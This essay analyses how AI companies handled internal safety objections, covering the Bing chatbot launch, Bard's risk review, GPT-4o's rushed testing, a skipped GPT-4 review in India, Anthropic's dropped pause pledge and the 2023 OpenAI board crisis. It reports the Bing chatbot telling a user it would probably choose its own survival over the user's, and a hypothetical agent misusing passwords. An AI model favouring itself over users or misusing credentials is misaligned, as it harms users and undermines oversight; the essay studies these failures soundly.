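Two years earlier, OpenAI had been the one urging caution. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. The Wall Street Journal reported that June that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to slow down. According to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, OpenAI warned that an inadequately trained version could give users strange answers, and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

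OpenAI, which had built the model, gave a specific warning, but it was advice that Microsoft could reject. OpenAI also had a reason to want Bing delayed, because ChatGPT was competing with it for public attention. The reports do not link the warning to the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, whose role in a test of GPT-4 in India is a separate question.

Some of Microsoft's own employees had raised broader concerns in 2022. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes documents in which ethicists and others wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. Managers can set such warnings aside more easily than OpenAI's warning about how this chatbot would answer its first users, because no test of a single product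 could confirm or refute the employees' broader claims before launch.

Those users soon encountered the behavior OpenAI had predicted. The chatbot told one of them that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Microsoft's post on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-powered answers were thumbs-up. It also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft then limited users to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day.

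The ratings were good despite the bizarre replies because most people asked a few questions and left, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. An average rating gives very little weight to a failure that occurs mainly in long conversations, however bad the failure is. Microsoft had this example of users' approval concealing a serious fault two years before the GPT-4o update.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the launch in an interview with Wired (quoted in an Ars Technica article reprinted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre). He said that Microsoft had first done a lot of work on a "safety harness", but that nobody could finish aligning a model in the lab. This is a good argument about faults that nobody can foresee, but it is weaker here because OpenAI had identified the fault in advance and suggested more training to fix it.

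In Microsoft's favour, the launch was a limited preview and the company restricted long chats before the end of February, so it may have done users little harm. But in March Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an e-mail that worrying just then about problems the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". Microsoft told TheWrap that it did not comment on rumours or speculation. If the Journal's report is right, Microsoft heard the objection and overruled it.

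### Bard and the deleted recommendation

Google's reviewers objected much more firmly to Bard, the company's chatbot response to ChatGPT. In March 2023, two members of the Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against Google's AI principles, submitted a risk evaluation and recommended blocking the release. They believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and was not ready despite its safeguards.

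Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Jen Gennai, the head of the group, then changed the document, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says instead that Gennai "overruled" the evaluation, with no mention of edits.

Gennai answered both reports. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had passed the analysis, with her additions, to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged a "limited experimental launch" appropriate. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

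An objection can be overruled or redefined. A redefined objection no longer applies, but only because the description has changed, and the fault is still there. One can check for this by restoring the old description and seeing whether the objection returns. An overruled objection still applies, and a file kept honestly contains both the objection and the decision to go ahead.

Bard is an example of redefinition in two ways. By Gennai's own explanation, the reviewers' view on whether to launch stopped counting because Google called the product an experiment. And if the Times' sources are right, the evaluation changed from a recommendation against launch into a list of risks, which puts much less pressure on readers to act.

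Gennai's reply to Bloomberg makes the reported edit more important. If senior leaders decided to launch Bard, they needed to know that two reviewers wanted to block the launch, and they could not overrule a recommendation that had never reached them. The officials who launched Challenger had likewise not received a recommendation against launching. Google's leaders may have heard about the doubts in other ways, since nearly 7,000 people had seen an employee's February message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. But an employee's message does not have the standing of a formal risk evaluation.

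Gennai's position has some merit. The head of a review group may correct her staff's work, and two reviewers can be wrong. Judging whether her corrections were fair would require both versions of the document. The label "experiment" also matters if it changes what a company releases. Google said that it had made Bard a limited experiment because of the internal debates, and Gennai said that additional guardrails and disclaimers had made it safer, so the objection was partly upheld.

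However, the label predated the evaluation. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders, after declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, decided that the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them experiments. The label also did little about the danger that worried the testers. One employee wrote that Bard's answers about scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death, and calling the product an experiment does not make such advice safer to follow.

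In December Gennai had also told her group that a score of 80 or 85% for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch, while child safety would still require 100%. Lowering the fairness standard showed the reviewers what kind of answer the company was hoping for, but it did not redefine an existing objection, because no one had yet applied the standard to Bard.

### One week to test GPT-4o

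When OpenAI first launched GPT-4o, in May 2024, its staff objected that they had too little time to test it. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal, the company's leaders set the launch date and testers squeezed their evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week, despite the complaints. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and one person complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe.

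The technology site Beebom, summarising a later report, says the testing period was nine days and that researchers worked 20 hours a day with no time to double-check their results. Outside experts had been trying unfinished versions for months, but this week was for OpenAI's new tests under its Preparedness Framework, which staff planned to start as soon as they had the model.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to run them. Held said the company would allow more time in future.

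The team had also agreed in April with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This plan was sensible because it made an objection much easier to uphold. The company could keep its launch date and its party and release a different model.

But the plan only worked if a result was clearly alarming and arrived within the week. An unclear result would have required another round of tests, and the schedule left no time for one. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited. The group's right to ask for more evidence is of little use if the evidence cannot arrive before the launch. A fixed date has much the same effect as the reversed burden of proof before Challenger, because any uncertainty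 that remains on the day counts in favour of launching.

Employees expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests, and OpenAI released it the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI overruled staff who complained about the schedule, but nobody is reported to have objected to the model itself. According to Beebom, later analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's standard for persuasion, and researchers worked on a fix after the release. OpenAI maintains that the model was safe to deploy. The public could not compare that judgement with the company's scorecard until OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

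## Safety reviews skipped, votes altered and rules changed before they applied

OpenAI's testers had only a week with GPT-4o, but they saw it before its public release and could have objected. A company does not need to overrule reviewers if it goes ahead before they finish or has already dropped the rule they would have relied on.

### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft let people in India use an early version of GPT-4 before the Deployment Safety Board, its joint review body with OpenAI, had finished reviewing it. Because Microsoft bypassed the review, the board could not object before people started using the model. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the episode in an April 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length.

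OpenAI's directors did not learn of the test from Altman, although he had spent many hours briefing them. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard of it only when an employee stopped her on her way out of a meeting and asked about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that it was "kind of completely ignored".

McCauley testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, she said that OpenAI's nonprofit structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. The directors could have demanded an explanation for the India test, or new rules for Microsoft, but only once they knew about the test,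 which they learned of because one employee happened to speak up.

None of these accounts describes anyone harmed by the test. Mowshowitz thinks the test had a lasting effect, because it put the idea of "Sydney", the code name of Microsoft's chatbot, into later models' training data. But the chatbot's public launch in February 2023 produced far more writing about Sydney, so later models would probably have learned about it anyway.

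Microsoft's decision can partly be defended, because a test in one country exposes fewer people than a worldwide launch, and real users find faults that reviewers miss. The two companies had agreed to review sufficiently capable models before their first release, and someone at Microsoft may have thought that a test did not count as a release. McCauley and Hilton were both on OpenAI's side of the partnership, so their accounts may leave out Microsoft's reasons. Still, if it was unclear whether the rule covered a test, the board should have decided that, rather than the people who wanted to run the test.

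David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified to the jury in Musk's case as an expert on nonprofits. Musk's lawyers, who were paying him $1,500 an hour, asked him to assume that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

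The same reasoning applies to India and does not depend on OpenAI being a nonprofit. Nobody can be sure a model is safe enough until someone has reviewed it. If a company forgives every skipped review that turns out well, employees will learn to skip reviews for models they feel confident about, and eventually they will feel confident about a dangerous one.

A skipped review is also easy to miss afterwards. Microsoft's 2023 account of the joint board listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through its process, which can be true even though the India test came first. Detecting the bypass requires comparing the date the board finished with the date the first outside user got access, not just confirming that a review took place.

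### Murati's check on a claimed exemption

Schizer's assumption about GPT-4 Turbo conflicts with testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a video deposition played in court in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the company's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked if she believed Altman had been telling the truth. Murati said she checked the claim and made sure the board reviewed the model.

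McCauley also testified about the supposed legal clearance and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to a trial report reposted by Sarkariforms. In that report the clearance is connected with the India test, but in other accounts they are separate events. If Murati is right, the India test was a bypass and the GPT-4 Turbo case was a failed attempt at one.

Neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have publicly answered the specific claim about the lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported OpenAI's general answer, which was that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to Musk's own AI company. Musk lost the case, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #73*. But he had sued over OpenAI's charitable mission, so his defeat does not show whether Altman misled Murati.

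Murati testified under oath, which counts in her favour, but she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and she testified that Altman had undermined her. Her "no" also doesn't establish whether Altman lied or had misunderstood a lawyer. This makes little difference to the safety of the process, because an honest mistake by the chief executive would have let the model past the board just as easily as a lie.

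The attempt failed because Murati doubted what her boss had told her, knew whom to ask and was senior enough to insist on a review. A more junior employee might have had the same doubts and let the matter drop. Even if Murati had caught nine out of ten false exemptions, the chance of at least one getting through in ten attempts would have been about 65%.

Murati was not equally firm about every safety commitment. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2%. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. She left the company in 2024, and scrutiny of claimed exemptions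 then depended on her successor being as suspicious of them as she had been.

A remark about the lawyers should not have been enough to release the model. A more reliable process would require the board's approval before anyone could switch the model on for users, and would treat missing approval as a refusal. A false claim of exemption would then work only if the board believed it. OpenAI has since moved part of the way toward this, because its Safety Advisory Group now decides whether a model needs review in unclear cases. But leadership can still decide on a release without the group, so the chief executive no longer needs to claim an exemption.

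In February 2024, many OpenAI employees learned from the Wall Street Journal that Altman wanted to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that he had "looped in" the safety teams, and Leike wrote to him urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the project. Employees who heard that the safety teams were involved could easily have assumed that those teams had no objection, even if the teams had only been told about the plan.

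Murati testified that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. When one executive relays approvals by word of mouth, the lawyers, the engineers and the safety board may each believe that one of the others has checked. They discover the mistake only if they compare what they have heard, as Murati did.

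### Karnofsky's vote in the minutes

Written records can also be wrong, though they are the obvious remedy. Early in Altman's time as chief executive, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, owned by the original nonprofit, that limited investors' earnings. Holden Karnofsky, then a director of the nonprofit, objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit's stake, saying, "I can't do that in good faith."

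Karnofsky voted against the plan, according to notes from the time that Farrow and Marantz cite. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The official minutes list his vote as an abstention, and the reporters write that OpenAI apparently recorded it that way without his consent.

OpenAI disputes this. It told the magazine that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining, and it produced the minutes. The minutes cannot settle the question because their accuracy is in dispute. The employees' memories are better evidence, but they concern a meeting several years earlier, and notes written at the time would normally be more reliable if whoever took them was paying attention. Karnofsky is the brother-in-law of Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs its rival Anthropic, so readers may suspect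 that Karnofsky has a motive to criticise OpenAI today. That relationship does not explain why notes from the time would record a vote against.

If the notes are right, the board overruled Karnofsky, and OpenAI then changed the record of his objection. The vote was already over, so the change could only have affected what later readers believed about it. The reported edit to Google's Bard evaluation came before the decision and could have changed the launch. Karnofsky was objecting to a corporate structure, not a model, but that structure determined who would control later models and profit from them, and a release committee's minutes could be altered in the same way.

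Those later readers would include anyone trying to work out how often a company listens to its overseers. Suppose reviewers object ten times and the company upholds two of the objections, a rate of 20%. If the minutes record four of the eight overruled objections as abstentions, only six objections remain on file and the rate appears to be 33%, which makes the company look more responsive than it is.

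Mistakes of this kind are unlikely to be random. People have little reason to soften a dissent over something trivial, but a dissent that might prompt an investigation is awkward for everyone who voted the other way. The minutes may therefore be least reliable about the most important decisions. But an abstention isn't always a hidden objection, since directors also abstain because they have a conflict of interest or haven't read the papers. Someone counting objections from minutes should treat abstentions as unresolved and look for what the director wrote before and after the vote.

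The formal record of the Challenger launch would have been misleading in the same way, since it ended with Thiokol's recommendation to launch.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said the system of levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training.

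On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and removed this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provisions for external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

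Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pledge was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, also reported that Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

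The argument has some force, because a pause by one company would not stop its competitors, and Anthropic might lose money, staff and influence while they caught up. Critics can reply that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. A promise to pause alone matters most when others refuse to pause, so their refusal is a weak reason for abandoning it. Every other developer can also use the same excuse. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

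The complaint about regulation is only partly convincing. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so others had followed Anthropic's example to some extent, though this didn't mean its competitors would stop when it did.

The old rule was also weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic judged whether its own safeguards were adequate and could rewrite the policy whenever it liked. An Anthropic director defended the change by writing that the company was no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up and ignore his orders so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. Unlike Odysseus, who could not untie himself, Anthropic could always release itself from its commitment, though it had to do so in public and take the criticism. Anthropic's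 own list of versions shows three more revisions by the end of May 2026.

### Whether changing a rule in advance overrides anyone

In the terms used so far, Anthropic did not overrule an objection when it dropped the pledge, because the pledge was a rule and not an overseer's statement about a particular decision. Dropping it did not redefine an objection either, for the same reason that Google's lower fairness standard did not.

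But the change took power away from future overseers. Under the old policy, a reviewer who found the safeguards inadequate could point to the company's promise to stop. To continue, the company would have had to argue that the safeguards were adequate or break its word. Under the new policy, the reviewer can still warn that the safeguards are inadequate, but has to persuade the company that pausing is worthwhile.

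How close this comes to an override depends on what the company knew when it changed the rule. The hypothetical coding agent described earlier misused passwords in 4 of every 1,000 jobs, and the limit was 1. If the company had raised the limit to 5 one year before building the agent, it would have been making policy, perhaps badly. Doing so the day after the head of the review group sent her memo would have overridden her, even though the agent would then have met the rules. Most real changes fall somewhere in between, when a company can already guess which model will exceed the limit.

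Anthropic was probably anticipating such a model. By April, according to Mowshowitz, it was working with leading cybersecurity companies to fix thousands of previously unknown software flaws that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found. This does not show that the old policy would have required a pause, or that Anthropic changed the policy because of Mythos. It would help to know what Anthropic's staff had already measured by 24 February, and whether anyone responsible for safety had advised the company to keep the pledge. Anyone who gave that advice was overruled in the ordinary sense, whatever the merits of the new policy.

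Anthropic at least announced what it was doing. OpenAI's charter promised that if a careful rival was close to building human-level AI, the company would stop competing with it and start helping it. Amodei still worked at OpenAI when it was negotiating a deal with Microsoft, and he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to keep this promise. Altman agreed. As the deal was about to close, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. According to the New Yorker, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made a colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

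The charter's wording stayed the same, but OpenAI could no longer be sure of keeping the promise. This was a reversal, because Amodei's demand had succeeded at first and the contract then undid it. Someone reading only the charter would not have noticed. OpenAI also escaped its commitment of computing power to the superalignment team without amending it. It never announced that the promised 20% had become 1 or 2%, though it disputes that it kept the better hardware for profitable work.

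Critics can object to a public amendment, but the amendment also releases the company from its earlier rule. California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, but not for skipping a pause that the developer removed before it was due.

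## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman and its reversal

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, a power that no safety team or advisory group has. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

On paper, the board was unusually strong. A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed all of OpenAI's activities, including the company that built and sold ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) noted that the nonprofit's directors did not answer to shareholders, and quoted the promise in OpenAI's charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. The independent directors also held no shares in OpenAI, so they had no financial stake in a launch.

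Four of the board's six members dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board.

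### The case against Altman

Toner testified in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior", rather than a single offence, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Their discussions began partly because Sutskever had come to her with worries he had been considering for about a year. He had also discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati "for a long time" (The Star, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*).

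Sutskever described in sworn testimony in October 2025 how he put together the case against Altman (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). One of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and sent it to the three independent directors using a form of disappearing e-mail. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear.

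The directors had complaints of their own. Toner said in a 2024 interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*), and she later said much the same under oath. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner had just co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. She says the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing Altman by then.

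The trial evidence makes the board's case for dismissing Altman look weaker than it did in 2023. Sutskever testified that he had considered Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her, though within weeks he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

Sutskever's evidence was also second-hand, since most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo discussed the supposed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo to skip its safety review, but Sutskever had not asked the lawyer involved about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

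Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times. The directors were therefore relying heavily on material from an executive who did not want Altman removed, and they were about to give her his job.

### Five days in November

The four directors removed Altman at a virtual meeting on the Friday. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. The announcement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman, who was to lose the chair but keep his job, resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people left that evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

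The dismissal also surprised Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Satya Nadella said that day that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and "to Mira and the team". He mildly supported the board's choice, or at least did not attack it.

Over the weekend Altman ran what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" from his house in San Francisco. He told the New Yorker, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". In one call the board pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality," though Altman does not recall saying it.

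The directors also met OpenAI's executives, who said that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who remembers her putting it more bluntly, said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not such circumstances.

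Toner's reply has a logic to it, since a charity that exists to make AI go well should prefer its own closure to becoming a danger. But she was speaking to people whose jobs depended on OpenAI, and the board had not shown them any danger. The employees later quoted the remark against her.

CTech reported Sutskever's testimony that the remaining directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was "not excited" about it. OpenAI's executives wanted the directors to resign, but on Sunday the directors replaced Murati as chief executive after two days with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shear promised to investigate how the board had handled the dismissal.

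Microsoft changed the board's situation that same night. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new AI research team. He also said he was still committed to OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board. They threatened to move to Microsoft unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. They suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd for the board. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for them all, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The employees also said that senior leaders had tried to address the board's concerns, and complained that the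 directors had never backed up their allegations with evidence.

More than 500 people had signed the letter when it first appeared. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of the 770 staff, or 97%, had signed by the end of Monday. Sutskever was among them. He testified that he had deliberately stayed off the internet after the vote and did not know at first about the revolt or Microsoft's plans. He said he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. His change left three directors holding out.

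Employees also had money at stake. The dismissal coincided with a tender offer, in which investors offer to buy shares that staff already hold. If OpenAI fell apart, nobody would buy those shares at the offered price. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million, although the company's value had risen a great deal by then.

The board gave in on Tuesday 21 November. Altman became chief executive again and Brockman returned, but neither got his board seat back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. An outside investigation was also planned. Nadella called the changes to the board a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

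### Formal and real authority

In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played in court, Altman said that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a governance failure of its own kind (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

Economists typically describe this gap as one between formal authority, the right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over it. A boss can have formal authority without real authority. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997).

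In their model, the reason is information. A boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss finds out, the boss chooses the project. Otherwise the boss will usually accept an informed subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a board learns enough in time to judge 2 decisions in 10, and the chief executive understands 9 in 10, the chief executive has real authority over 72% of them (0.8 × 0.9).

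This describes the board's position before November quite well. The directors had formal authority over the launch of ChatGPT but could not use it because they didn't know about the launch. McCauley testified that the board's main means of overseeing the company was "being called into question", because the directors could not trust what they heard. On this reading, they dismissed Altman to recover the real authority he had been keeping from them.

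But the board lost that weekend because it did not control the staff, computing power and money that OpenAI needed. Lack of information was not the cause, since the board had already decided to dismiss Altman and had done so.

The staff could leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire all of them made their threat to quit much more believable. Hundreds of researchers looking for jobs one by one would have scattered, and many might have stayed at OpenAI.

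Microsoft also supplied most of OpenAI's computing power. Semafor's *How Satya Nadella won* reported that OpenAI's contract barred it from taking its technology to another large cloud company, and that much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment came as credits for Microsoft's own cloud. Microsoft also had the right to use what OpenAI had already built. "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data," Nadella said that week in On with Kara Swisher's *Satya Nadella on hiring Sam Altman* (2023). He was overstating Microsoft's position, since most of "the people" still worked for OpenAI. OpenAI's venture capital investors backed the staff as well.

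So although the directors could choose who ran OpenAI, other people could cause the company to collapse. Murati testified that it "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If it had fallen apart, the board would have kept its legal powers over a nonprofit with a charter and perhaps two dozen employees, while Altman would have continued the same research at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to humanity.

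### What the outside investigation found

OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board.

They found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. They also found that the directors had not dismissed Altman over the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners. This contradicted an early theory, reported by Bloomberg from anonymous sources, that Altman and Sutskever had fallen out over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit its potential harm. Toner had also denied that a frightening technical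 advance was behind the decision.

WilmerHale criticised the directors for dismissing Altman in a hurry, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer. It found that they had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever also testified that the process was rushed, and he blamed the board's inexperience.

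The firm's central conclusion was that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding does little to vindicate Altman, because very little conduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive. The summary doesn't rule out that a sensible board could have decided it no longer trusted him. The new board nevertheless expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his board seat.

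OpenAI has never released a full report. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) criticized the company at the time for not explaining what caused the "loss of trust". Two years later, the New Yorker reported that many current and former employees were shocked by how little had been made public. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said that continuing doubts might require another investigation.

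The scope of the inquiry is also disputed. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale examined the issues that people had raised with the old board and others it found itself. Mowshowitz, drawing on the New Yorker's account, says the inquiry concentrated on whether Altman had committed crimes and calls it "mostly fake". *An OA update*, a 2024 forum post, relays a hearsay claim that the investigators offered witnesses no confidentiality. If it is true, employees who still worked for Altman had good reason to say little.

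Mowshowitz's verdict goes too far, because a sham inquiry would probably not have confirmed that the old board described its reasons accurately and had the right to act. But the committee that received the findings belonged to a board formed through the deal to bring Altman back. A finding that he had to go would have reopened the crisis, and Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* had already doubted, in November 2023, that the staff would accept any finding as grounds for removing him. A written report would have let outsiders judge whether this pressure affected the conclusions.

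### Does the reversal show that the board was powerless?

People who say that it does need to establish something like the following:

1. The board had the right to dismiss Altman and used it to oversee the company.
2. Others forced the board to undo its decision.
3. They could have done the same to any board, however good its reasons and its preparation.
4. A board that cannot keep a chief executive dismissed cannot stop him releasing a model either.

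Nobody seriously disputes the board's legal right to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale accepted it, and David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, testified that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. It is fair to call the dismissal an act of oversight, but the directors were judging Altman's candour, not the safety of a model, and no release depended on their decision.

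Candour and safety are hard to separate completely. The directors had not been told about ChatGPT's release or the test of GPT-4 in India, and Toner has said that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Without information it can trust, a board cannot judge whether to object to a release. So the directors were defending their *ability* to oversee releases, but their defeat is not an example of a company releasing a model over its board's objection.

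It is less clear than it seems that anyone forced the directors to reverse their decision. Altman confirmed at the trial, when questioned by OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt, that the old board had itself fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. The directors could have refused, and they might still have kept a good part of the staff. Not all of the 747 employees who signed the letter would necessarily have resigned. Signing carried almost no risk, particularly once everyone else had signed, while leaving for Microsoft would have meant giving up or risking valuable OpenAI shares.

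The board could not have known that, though, and if it was wrong, it would have lost both OpenAI and any influence over the people who had built its models. Its decision to give in was probably reasonable, but it still shows that the board's oversight was weak, because an overseer who can act only by wrecking the organisation will rarely think it worthwhile.

The directors won some concessions by giving in when they did. The employees had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, and an outside firm investigated the affair. Musk's lawyer suggested in court that Altman had demanded that the old board be removed and that he have a say, with Nadella's approval, over the new one. If so, Altman also got less than he wanted.

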